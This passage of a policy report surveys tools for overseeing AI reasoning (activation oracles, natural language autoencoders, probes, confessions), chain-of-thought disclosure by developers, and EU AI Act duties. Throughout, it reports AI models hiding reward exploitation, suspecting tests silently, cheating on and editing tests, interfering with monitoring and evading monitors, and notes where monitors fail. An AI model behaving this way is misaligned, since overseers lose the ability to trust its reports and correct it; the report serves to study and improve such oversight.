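Attribution graphs need expert interpretation, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a copy of a model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples and tested them on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. In another test, with models that secretly followed an encoded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%.

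A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. It consists of two copies of the model: one describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The usual score is:

variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs for its Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

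The most impressive result for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) comes from an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed tastes of the model that scored it in training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to discover the motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it had an NLA but could not see the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the model's internals. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time with an NLA.

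NLAs also suggest that Claude recognises tests more often than it says in its written reasoning. In a test of destructive coding actions, the descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of runs, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary use. Nobody can check directly what the model suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. In all eleven, the signs became less common or stayed the same. The researchers recommend using the figures to compare situations, since a rate of 16% doesn't mean that the model was 16% sure.

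#### False and uninformative descriptions

NLAs often invent details. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. A reader can catch this by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many tokens and tries to confirm them by other methods, as it did with the attribution graph for 491. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (2026) describes safety tests in which about half of oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

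A true description of a model's activations may still give an overseer no information beyond what is in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Text reconstruction can't fully explain NLA descriptions, however. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when models with different secret words were given identical text, the descriptions contained different words. But the right word appeared at only 14% to 27% of the positions examined.

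Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs further in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, with mixed results. They asked a small Qwen model to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the essays, so the activations held information that the model couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essays alone, which suggests that a stronger model reading the text can sometimes replace a tool that looks inside a weaker one. Longer training also made the NLAs worse at some auditing tasks, even as their reconstructions kept improving.

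The most discouraging test for oversight comes from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), in which a predictor reads the transcript of a conversation and judges whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed what the model did. The predictor can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. Bazzani and Mossing report that none of these tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

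### Two case studies by Li and colleagues

Evidence from inside a model is also easy to over-interpret. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that this evidence can't show whether a monitor will succeed, and that a monitor's success can't show what happened inside the model. They support each claim with a case study.

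Li and colleagues had a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They then fed its written analyses back through the model and trained probes on its internal activations to detect three steps of the reasoning, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes achieved AUROC scores between 0.84 and 0.98. But a classifier given only the words did about as well, so the probes may have detected only the content of the text.

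The researchers then suppressed the pattern of activations that the vulnerability probe relied on and ran the model again. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this is modest evidence that the pattern influenced the verdict.

A jury of three OpenAI models then rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. Its rating matched the human label in 25 of 59 cases, while always guessing "correct" would have matched in 31. In one case, the DeepSeek model's output included the false claim that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory to copy it. In C, a null character marks the end of a string, and the functions that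 measure and copy the string all stop at the same one, so the copy fits in the reserved memory. The jury accepted the claim, but two human reviewers rejected it.

A second human expert, given exactly what the jury saw, agreed with the first reviewer much more often than the jury did, so the jury had the information it needed but couldn't use it well. Its score probably understates its performance in practice, because Li and colleagues deliberately overrepresented monitor errors in the cases they chose. Other monitors might also do better. A jury with models from three companies beat the simple guess when it only had to separate correct analyses from all others.

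The second study used 398 multiple-choice questions with hints that attributed a wrong answer to an expert. On a question about a passage by Pope Urban II on Jerusalem, for example, the hint changed the DeepSeek model's answer from pilgrimage, which was correct, to trade routes. From questions like this, Li and colleagues took 11 cases in which the hint had changed the answer and 11 in which it hadn't. GPT-5.4, as the monitor, classified all 22 correctly.

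They also tried to find where in the network the hint took effect, using a method called activation patching. The researchers copy activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, then measure how far the model's preference returns to the right answer:

restoration = (patched − hinted) / (clean − hinted)

Restoration is the share of the hint's effect that patching reverses, measured by the model's margin in favour of the right answer over the hinted one. If the margin is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, patching has recovered 3 of the 6 points lost, or 50%. Patching a site that carries the hint's influence should restore more when the hint changed the answer than when it didn't. Only one of seven tests, a search across layers and tokens, found sites with this difference. The difference disappeared when the researchers patched those sites together and when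 they tried them on new cases.

The influence may be spread across the network, or the method may be too crude to find it. The monitor's perfect score is also weak evidence about the reasoning, because the monitor had the answer key. A simple rule that looked only at the final answer would have scored 22 out of 22 as well. About 73% of the chains of thought examined mentioned the expert, but that doesn't prove they describe how the hint worked.

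#### A standard for reporting claims

Publishing a chain of thought makes the text visible but does not show that it is faithful or useful for oversight. A developer that claims the text is faithful needs evidence linking it to the model's computation. To support a claim that it is useful for oversight, the developer needs a specified monitor that beats a simple baseline on new cases. Comparing the monitor's performance with and without the text would show whether the text itself helped.

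Li and colleagues propose attaching a "licensing statement" to every such claim. The statement specifies the property claimed and the material examined (activations, the raw chain of thought, a processed version of it, or an explanation written for users). It also labels each link between the model, its reasoning, its output and the monitor as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed only conditionally if it rests on an assumed link, and not at all if it needs an unsupported one.

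One hypothetical example is a university checking whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false appeals to authority. The second study would justify using the monitor to flag similar cases, but not showing students the chain of thought as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. The university could only provisionally assume that the answer was based on the written reasoning until someone edited that reasoning and checked whether the answer changed.

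The two studies are small, and neither establishes whether the reasoning was faithful, so they don't prove that these properties are independent. The standard is still useful because it would stop a developer from presenting evidence for one property as evidence for another.

### Asking the model to confess

A model can also report on itself, but it does this badly without training for it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of 0.04 between models' descriptions of their own tendencies and what they did, and the descriptions understated harmful behaviour.

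OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts. Another model scores the report for honesty. Admitting to cheating in the report can't lower the reward for the answer, so the model gains no reward by hiding it.

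Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so training favours cheating. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time, but an admission that points to the cheating is easy to verify and should succeed more often. The argument is weaker for a model that can predict which denials will fool the judge, because "I followed every instruction" may be as hard to check as the original answer.

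On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers on average. The share of violations it failed to confess to could be higher. If it had broken instructions in 22% of answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to a fifth of those violations. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to genuine confusion. Confessions also worked when the model had written no chain of thought.

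Barak and colleagues found that monitors did worse with a confession than with the chain of thought on many of OpenAI's monitorability tests about hints and biases. A confession also tends to cover only what the request asks about, whereas a chain of thought can reveal a problem that nobody had anticipated. A model may also confess to something untrue. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that one Llama model confessed to four traits it had never been trained to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. The rate was at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

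*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to a Qwen model. The observer uses the same network as the assistant and is trained with rewards for answers that match what the assistant does. On tests of behaviour such as flattery and cheating, the observer reached an average AUROC of 0.907. An outside model reading the transcript scored 0.828, an activation oracle 0.796 and the assistant, when asked directly, 0.776. Larger models trained on the same data scored no more than 0.684, so sharing the network probably matters. The assistant wrote no chain of thought in these tests, so they don't show that an observer would beat a monitor that could read one.

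### What an overseer would need

An outside overseer can use most of these methods on an open-weight model. For a hosted model, the developer has to provide access or run the method itself.

| Method | Access needed | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Very little once trained |
| Attribution graph or patching | The network's weights, or tools for reading and changing its activations | Repeated runs of the model, plus a trained sparse autoencoder for a graph |
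| Activation oracle | Activations and a copy of the model to train | About 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion one |
| NLA | Activations and two copies of the model to train | Reinforcement learning, then hundreds of tokens of text for each activation |
| Confession | A model trained to confess, and permission to request the report | One extra answer |

The overseer doesn't always have to train a new NLA for each version of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an existing NLA also works on lightly modified copies of the model it was trained on, with a noticeable loss of accuracy only for the largest model they tested.

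Google and OpenAI already use activations to protect products in public use. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards. Both are meant to catch users who want help with cyberattacks. OpenAI also describes a system of classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions to catch misconduct by the model itself. Anthropic has used NLAs in pre-release audits, including those of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but considers them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

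People who hope to replace the chain of thought note that these methods don't depend on what the model writes. Barak and colleagues think confessions could remain useful if future chains of thought become less legible, and Anthropic expects to make NLAs cheaper and more reliable. UK AISI is more cautious, saying that emerging methods are not yet mature enough to make up for a loss of current oversight. It recommends developing them now as fallbacks, but warns that future models' internal representations may also become harder to interpret.

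The evidence favours AISI's view for now. Most successes involve a single fact or motive, such as a secret word or a suspicion of being tested, while a chain of thought can set out a plan with dozens of steps. A developer that lost readable reasoning today would probably have to rely mainly on watching the model's actions, and use probes for the few kinds of misconduct it had thought to label in advance.

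## What developers disclose, and to whom

Almost every test described so far needs the raw chain of thought, the activations or the model's weights. For a hosted model, these sit on the developer's servers, and the developer decides who else sees them. Customers pay for every token of a model's reasoning but usually can't read the original text. The public gets test results in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. A few outside evaluators have read raw chains of thought, on terms they agreed with the developers.

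### What a paying customer gets back

Suppose the online shop reaches its coding agent through an API, which lets the shop's software send requests to a hosted model and receive replies. The agent writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and then changes the test. What the shop receives depends on which company runs the model.

A current Claude model returns an empty reasoning field unless the shop asks for a summary, which a different model writes. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The reply also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the agent uses tools, the shop has to send this copy back unchanged with its next request so the model can continue where it stopped. The shop therefore has the agent's sentence about changing the expected value on its own computers but can't read it.

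OpenAI also withholds the raw text. It provides a summary only on request, and may first require the customer to verify their organisation. Google offers summaries of what it calls the model's "raw thoughts" for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the company's Interactions API by default returns only the final output and an encrypted record of the reasoning.

Developers of open-weight models show much more of their models' reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an API that returns the chain of thought with the answer, and reasoning is on by default. In its example, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, and the customer can read the model's reasoning that it needs the date before it can look up the forecast. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, does much the same for its leading model, according to Kimi's *use thinking models*. The French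 company Mistral returns a "full thinking chunk" when the customer sets the reasoning effort to high. These companies would gain less from hiding the text, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and read everything it writes.

| Developer | Returned by default | Available on request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (current Claude models) | Encrypted reasoning with no readable text | A summary |
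| OpenAI | No readable reasoning | A summary |
| Google (Gemini 3 and 2.5, Interactions API) | Encrypted reasoning with no readable text | A summary |
| DeepSeek (V4) | The chain of thought | More or less reasoning |
| Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | The chain of thought | More or less reasoning |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge for the full reasoning whether or not they show any of it, so a customer can measure how much is missing. If the customer pays for 6,000 tokens of reasoning and gets a 150-token summary, the summary is 2.5% as long as the original. If the count fell from 6,000 to 300 on similar tasks, the customer would also know that the agent was writing less down, though not why.

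Several recent Claude models can also write short progress notes between actions for the person watching the agent. In Anthropic's example, the model tells the user that the software never refreshes an expired login token and says it is about to edit a file to fix this. Such a note could have helped the shop's programmer just before the agent changed the test. But the model can skip any note, and it writes fewer at higher effort and in long series of actions, when a person is most likely to lose track. Because it writes the notes for an audience, it may also be as selective in them as in its final answers.

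### From visible thinking to an empty field

OpenAI set the pattern for closed models in September 2024, when it hid o1's chain of thought. DeepSeek, by contrast, let customers read the chain of thought of its R1 model in January 2025. It invited them to "view, display, and distill it", which means they could also use it to train other models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, returned its full thinking, which for a few months put Anthropic closer to DeepSeek than to OpenAI. The Claude 4 models followed in May, and *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's guide from that summer, describes their visible thinking as a summary. Anthropic said at the launch that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to need condensing, so customers presumably still saw the full thinking most of the time. In January 2026, Amazon's guide to running Claude on AWS, also titled *Extended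 thinking*, still told customers to contact their account team if they wanted Claude 4's full thinking.

Anthropic's current guide describes all visible thinking as a summary, and its newer models omit the summary unless the customer requests it. Anthropic says this default is for speed, because the answer starts to appear sooner when the server doesn't have to send the thinking first. Accounts of Anthropic's policy conflict because pages that describe Claude's thinking as fully visible, as summarised or as available by arrangement were each right about some model at some time.

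### The reasons for hiding it

The commercial reason for withholding chains of thought is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. A rival could send a leading model many hard problems, save the replies and train its own model to imitate them. The rival's model would learn little from a bare answer to a maths problem, but a chain of thought also shows the steps used to reach it.

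Both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict what customers can do with their models' reasoning. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning if a customer moves a conversation to a different family of models or to another organisation, and calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation". From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also removes the reasoning if the customer edits anything that came before it. A request for Claude to print its internal reasoning in its answer may be refused, and Anthropic categorises such refusals as "reasoning_extraction".

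The risk of distillation is a good reason not to give every customer raw reasoning, because a company that wants to copy a model needs large amounts of that reasoning and is hard to tell apart from other heavy users. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the transcript of a single incident from the business it harmed. It also doesn't rule out access under contract. Amazon's advice to contact an account team suggests that Anthropic was once willing to consider exceptions even for ordinary business customers.

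A second concern is that a model's chain of thought may contain dangerous information even when its answer doesn't. For example, a model asked how to make a toxin may write out part of the method in its reasoning before refusing to answer. Davies and Bearman accept this as a legitimate reason for caution. Developers can partly address it by removing the dangerous passages. Anthropic's API already uses a separate type of block for reasoning withheld on safety grounds, so customers can see that something is missing. Outside evaluators who test for dangerous knowledge need to read these passages, so developers should give them secure access rather than withhold the passages.

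The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that leading AI developers set up to work on safety. Its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) argues that monitoring works only if developers preserve the authenticity of the chain of thought, so they should prefer not to train it to "look nice". The Forum declines to recommend publishing chains of thought because publication would pressure developers to "sanitize" or "curate" them. Korbak and colleagues had raised the same worry six months earlier.

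A chatbot might call a customer gullible in its published reasoning, then write a polite reply. If a screenshot spreads and the company penalises such remarks in training, the model may stop writing them but still treat customers as gullible, much as OpenAI's model went on cheating.

However, the brief gives no example of a developer that tidied its models' reasoning because people could read it. DeepSeek and Moonshot show their models' reasoning, so researchers could look for signs that these companies trained it to look good, though it would be hard to separate the effect of publication from other differences between the companies. The Forum's members would themselves have to publish their models' reasoning, and they have commercial reasons to prefer secrecy.

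Even if the Forum is right, its argument applies only to making reasoning public. An evaluator or regulator could read the reasoning confidentially, without screenshots of it circulating. The brief recommends that developers run standard tests of monitorability, once these exist, and report the results "as appropriate". It also presents its advice as one consideration among many. For example, it accepts that training a model's reasoning steps directly might turn out to be worth doing for safety, even if this made the model somewhat less monitorable.

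Summaries have the advantage of letting a developer make its product sound considerate without altering the chain of thought. Anthropic notes that the thinking model never receives the summary, so editing it needn't affect how the model reasons.

### What a summary loses

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning, but which ideas are key depends on what the reader wants to know. In the shop's case, a summary that mentioned only the rounding mismatch might cover most of the 6,000 tokens but leave out the one remark an overseer needs.

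A summary also hides how readable the original was. In the compressed version of the shop's example, the agent wrote "Disc mismatch, T-side heavy, go E." A summariser might turn this into a fluent sentence about weighing two repairs, whether it understood the shorthand or guessed. The shop couldn't tell which, and it wouldn't notice if the agent's reasoning became harder to follow from one model to the next.

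In an October 2026 report about an agent that had interfered with its monitoring, OpenAI printed extracts from the chains of thought next to "plain-language interpretations", according to Davies and Bearman. This is better than giving customers only a summary, because readers can check each interpretation against the original.

Summarising chains of thought can also make tests of faithfulness less accurate. Suppose that, in a hint test, a hint changes the model's answer in 80 cases and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 60 of them, for a true score of 75%. If the summariser omits the mention in a third of those 60 cases, a tester who reads only the summaries finds 40 mentions and reports 50%. A summariser could also make a model's reasoning look more faithful than it is by adding a sensible reason that was not in the original.

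The measures that make reasoning harder to copy also hinder independent research. Researchers can't use these APIs to run tests that delete, damage or reword the reasoning. When the thinking field comes back empty, Anthropic ignores anything the customer writes in it and uses the encrypted copy. Researchers also can't keep the reasoning fixed while changing an earlier tool result, which would help show what the reasoning depended on. If they try, the request may fail with recent Claude models, and with GPT-6.2 the API drops the reasoning.

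The encrypted copy might still be useful after an incident. A business that kept it would have a sealed record of the agent's reasoning from the time of the event. The developer's servers can already decrypt the copy to continue a conversation, so the developer could in principle decrypt it for an investigator.

### What the public can learn

The public can read the raw reasoning of closed models only in extracts that someone with access has chosen to publish, and otherwise depends on what developers report about it. Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed in their latest system cards and in their research from the previous year, up to mid-October 2026. They marked each company's disclosure as full, partial or absent on five indicators, one for each of their five conditions. All three companies got the same marks.

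| Indicator | Mark | What the companies disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning, and details of the model's architecture | Partial | Some access for selected evaluators |
| Naturalness (how readable the reasoning is) | Partial | Evidence on legibility, with different definitions |
| Faithfulness | Partial | Test results from Anthropic and OpenAI, and mainly separate research papers from Google DeepMind |
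| Detection (how much harmful behaviour the monitor catches) | Partial | Results from different sets of staged misbehaviour |
| Uplift | Full | Monitor performance with and without the reasoning |

A "partial" mark typically means that a company tested only one area, used only one method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of the underlying data. These shortcomings are very different. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports, while Anthropic regularly publishes a score for unfaithful thinking, yet both get "partial". Google DeepMind also gets "partial" for naturalness, although it measures legibility much as Davies and Bearman recommend.

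The "full" marks for uplift also need careful reading, because Anthropic's seems generous by Davies and Bearman's own standard. They recommend disclosing monitor results for actions alone, for reasoning alone and for both together, across a range of standard threats. OpenAI was the first to report uplift in a system card, for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, and Google DeepMind now publishes results for all three views. Davies and Bearman describe Anthropic's disclosure as a comparison with and without reasoning on a single evaluation, SHADE-Arena, in which agents attempt sabotage while a monitor watches.

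Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible because each indicator has been reported by at least one company. That reason holds only if partial reports count, since uplift is the only indicator that any company has reported in full.

#### How the indicators were chosen

The report also scores 21 possible indicators from 1 to 5 on how informative each would be, whether a method for measuring it exists, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers are to agree to publish it. These scores do not rate the companies. Outside access to raw reasoning scored 5, 5, 5, 3 and 4, for the highest total, 22. Details of the architecture totaled 17, with only 2 for the likelihood that developers would agree to publish them.

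Davies assigned the scores and Guest reviewed them. They then showed the top-scoring indicators to about ten researchers, including some at leading AI companies. Only the two ends of the scale have definitions, so small differences in score mean little. For example, the detection rate in tests scored 19 and became one of the five indicators. Real incidents in which a model got past a monitor scored 18 and were left out, though the public would arguably learn more from them.

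The method also favours information that is easy to publish. Davies and Bearman call training pressure on the chain of thought the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning, and it got the top score for informativeness. But it scored 1 for verifiability and 2 for everything else, so its total was only 12 and the audit doesn't cover it. A company could therefore get full marks on all five indicators without saying whether it had trained its models' reasoning to look good.

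#### Why the figures can't be compared

Each company chooses its own tests, monitors and measures, and mostly runs the tests in private. The same result can look so different under different measures that a reader who sees only the headline figures wouldn't recognize it. Suppose a monitor catches 50% of cheating runs from actions alone and 70% when it can also read the reasoning, and clears 90% of honest runs in both cases. One company could report a 0.18 uplift in g-mean², from 0.45 to 0.63. Another could report that detection rose by 20 percentage points, and a third that reading the reasoning cut missed cases by 40%.

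The tests also differ. OpenAI reports combined detection results from ordinary conditions and separate scores for conditions in which the model tries to avoid detection. Anthropic uses several collections of adversarial cases. Google DeepMind includes honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and tasks in a version of its own codebase. A monitor might do well on one company's tests and badly on another's, so a higher figure from one company could reflect an easier test.

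Comparing a company's new model with its previous one is safer, provided the test stays the same. OpenAI found Astra's control over its chain of thought "substantially higher" than that of earlier models. Anthropic reported that control had "slightly increased" in Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Claude Mythos Preview, at least with the prompt that worked best. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its reasoning after adjusting for reasoning length. These results show how control is changing within each company's models, but can't be used to rank the companies' current models against each other.

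Publishing bad results also exposes a company to criticism. OpenAI's account of Astra's reduced monitorability drew critical press coverage and questions from US Senator Chris Van Hollen. A company that ran fewer tests would have had less to explain. The scrutiny didn't keep Astra off the market, and Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational damage may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

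### What outside evaluators have seen

Outside evaluators can avoid some of these problems by reading the raw text and running their own tests. The best precedent is the METR pilot that Davies and Bearman cite, which covered February and March 2026 and led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* that May. The developers gave METR far more access than any customer gets, including access to internal models, which a system card for a public release may not describe.

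An evaluator with this kind of access can find problems that published scores would not reveal. In October 2026, METR reported weaknesses in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. A detection score measures a monitor's performance only on the runs the monitor receives, so it would not show that other runs had been left out.

Access to a model's reasoning is less useful without enough time to test the model. AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning but had little time for testing, and when it reported its results it had only preliminary evidence on how legible that reasoning stays over a long task.

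Companies have said a little about the terms on which they would give access in future. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind may let evaluators see "raw chain-of-thought traces to bound latent capabilities", if this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Bounding a latent capability means working out the most a model could do, including abilities that don't show in its answers. This purpose fits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help make a weapon, but fits less well if the evaluator suspects that the model's reasoning is unfaithful or that the developer's monitor misses too much.

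In an October 2026 statement, Anthropic said it would "generally seek" to share information about model architecture with evaluators when it is "highly relevant" to assessing a risk, but warned of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". The dispute over Astra's looping shows that evaluators need these details, because someone who reads only the chain of thought can't tell how much computation the model did between one token and the next.

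These terms are better than none, and the worry about leaks is reasonable. But words such as "may", "proportionate" and "generally seek" let the developer judge how much an evaluator needs. If the two disagree, the evaluator can insist only if a contract or law gives it that right.

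## What existing law requires

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States gives customers or the public a right to read a model's raw chain of thought. The European Commission can probably demand to see it, and outside evaluators can expect access from developers that have signed an EU code of practice. But none of these laws clearly requires a developer to record and keep the model's reasoning when it responds to an ordinary customer's request, so that reasoning may no longer exist when a regulator asks for it.

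### Documentation duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models bind "providers", mainly the companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market. *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to supply it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Providers must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

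Two annexes list the minimum contents. Annex XI, for the authorities, includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and energy use. Annex XII is a shorter list for companies that build on the model. Neither mentions a model's reasoning, so a developer could satisfy both without revealing how legible or faithful its model's chain of thought is.

The Model Documentation Form turns these lists into a template. It has fields for the model's name and release date, architecture, size, inputs and outputs, distribution and licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy. No field covers the chain of thought. The fields for architecture and design come closest, and might reveal a feature like the looping reported in Astra.

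The Form belongs to the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Under the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office can ask only for the items "strictly necessary" for its tasks. Companies building on a model can ask for further information and should normally get it within 14 days. The online shop could therefore ask how often its agent's reasoning omits what drove an action, which is arguably a limitation it needs to understand. But the developer could cite trade secrets and refuse to hand over the reasoning itself.

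Signatories must keep old versions of this documentation until ten years after the model's release. This requirement preserves a description of the model but no record of what the model did for any customer.

Open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. This exemption does little to limit oversight of reasoning, since overseers can already read the raw reasoning text of these models.

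### Extra duties for the most advanced models

Systemic risk is roughly a risk specific to the most advanced models that could cause large-scale harm. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. *Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. The text of these duties doesn't mention reasoning either.

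Ansari (2026) objects in *Beyond Training* that such thresholds count only the computing power used in training. A model can gain abilities by reasoning for longer after its release without getting closer to the threshold. The European Commission can partly correct for this, because its guidance on agents notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk.

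### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code, published in July 2025, explicitly refers to chains of thought, but its legal force is indirect. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the Commission's list of signatories. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act, but can demonstrate compliance in other ways. Even for signatories, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

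#### An example, not a requirement

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists eight examples of safety mitigations, the last of which is "other emerging safety mitigations, such as for achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning". Signatories promise to implement "appropriate" mitigations, so they can leave out any of the eight if their other safeguards are good enough.

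The word "appropriate" still imposes some requirement. The chapter defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", and its introduction adds that signatories will often need at least the state of the art. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all test monitors that read their models' reasoning. A signatory that stopped using this method would probably have to explain to the AI Office what had replaced it.

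The chapter is stricter about mitigations that a developer relies on. If a developer uses chain-of-thought monitoring as part of its case that a model is safe enough to release, it must test how well the monitoring works, including under adversarial pressure. It must also consider how likely the monitoring is to become less effective, a possibility that is hard to dismiss after Astra.

#### Access for evaluators

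Signatories also promise to let outside evaluators examine chains of thought, both before and after a model's release.

- **Before release**, evaluation teams should get adequate access, "as appropriate" including activations and chains of thought. They also need enough time, which AISI lacked with Astra. For most risks, this means at least 20 business days.
- **After release**, an "adequate number" of independent evaluators should get free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This includes their chains of thought, "if available".

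The chapter doesn't specify whether evaluators must get the raw text, so a developer might offer summaries and cite the phrase "if available" to argue that nothing else is available. Samwald and colleagues also list monitoring of "hidden chains-of-thought" among the methods for developers, which could suggest that outsiders need not see them. The better reading is probably that evaluators should get the raw text, because signatories agree to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a summary can omit what an evaluator is looking for.

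Neither form of access is required for a model that is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. A developer can also release a model without outside evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

One of the chapter's examples of how to show that a test is sound is to use reasoning traces "representative of the model's 'inner workings' and legible by evaluators". This comes close to two of Davies and Bearman's five conditions, legibility and faithfulness, but it is one item in a long list of options.

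#### Reports to the AI Office

Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. The report must cover major changes that affect how risks should be managed, and one of the chapter's examples is a model whose chain of thought is "less legible by humans". Astra seems to be a clear case because its reasoning is more compressed. The report must also describe the model's architecture in general terms, and the AI Office can ask for a detailed description. The Office could therefore find out whether Astra is looped, even if the public can't.

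For each relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. These may be "trajectories", or step-by-step records of what an agent did, but Samwald and colleagues don't specify whether a sample must include the reasoning. Five samples would rarely reveal an uncommon problem anyway. If a model writes about avoiding its monitor in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing this at least once is:

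1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

With 300 samples, the chance would be 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and developers must include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. This requirement could be more useful than the random samples, but it relies on the developer to notice the run and recognise its importance.

Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

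#### Explaining a serious incident

After a serious incident, signatories must give the AI Office a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring an explanation of why a model did something. A good analysis would draw on the chain of thought, though a developer could try to write one from the inputs and actions alone.

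Signatories must keep the relevant information they gather about incidents for at least five years. But the drafters warn that information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident, so they call for processes to document relevant information in advance. They don't say that this includes raw reasoning, or how long a developer should keep it when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

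### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing strength: requesting information, evaluating a model, and ordering measures such as a recall.

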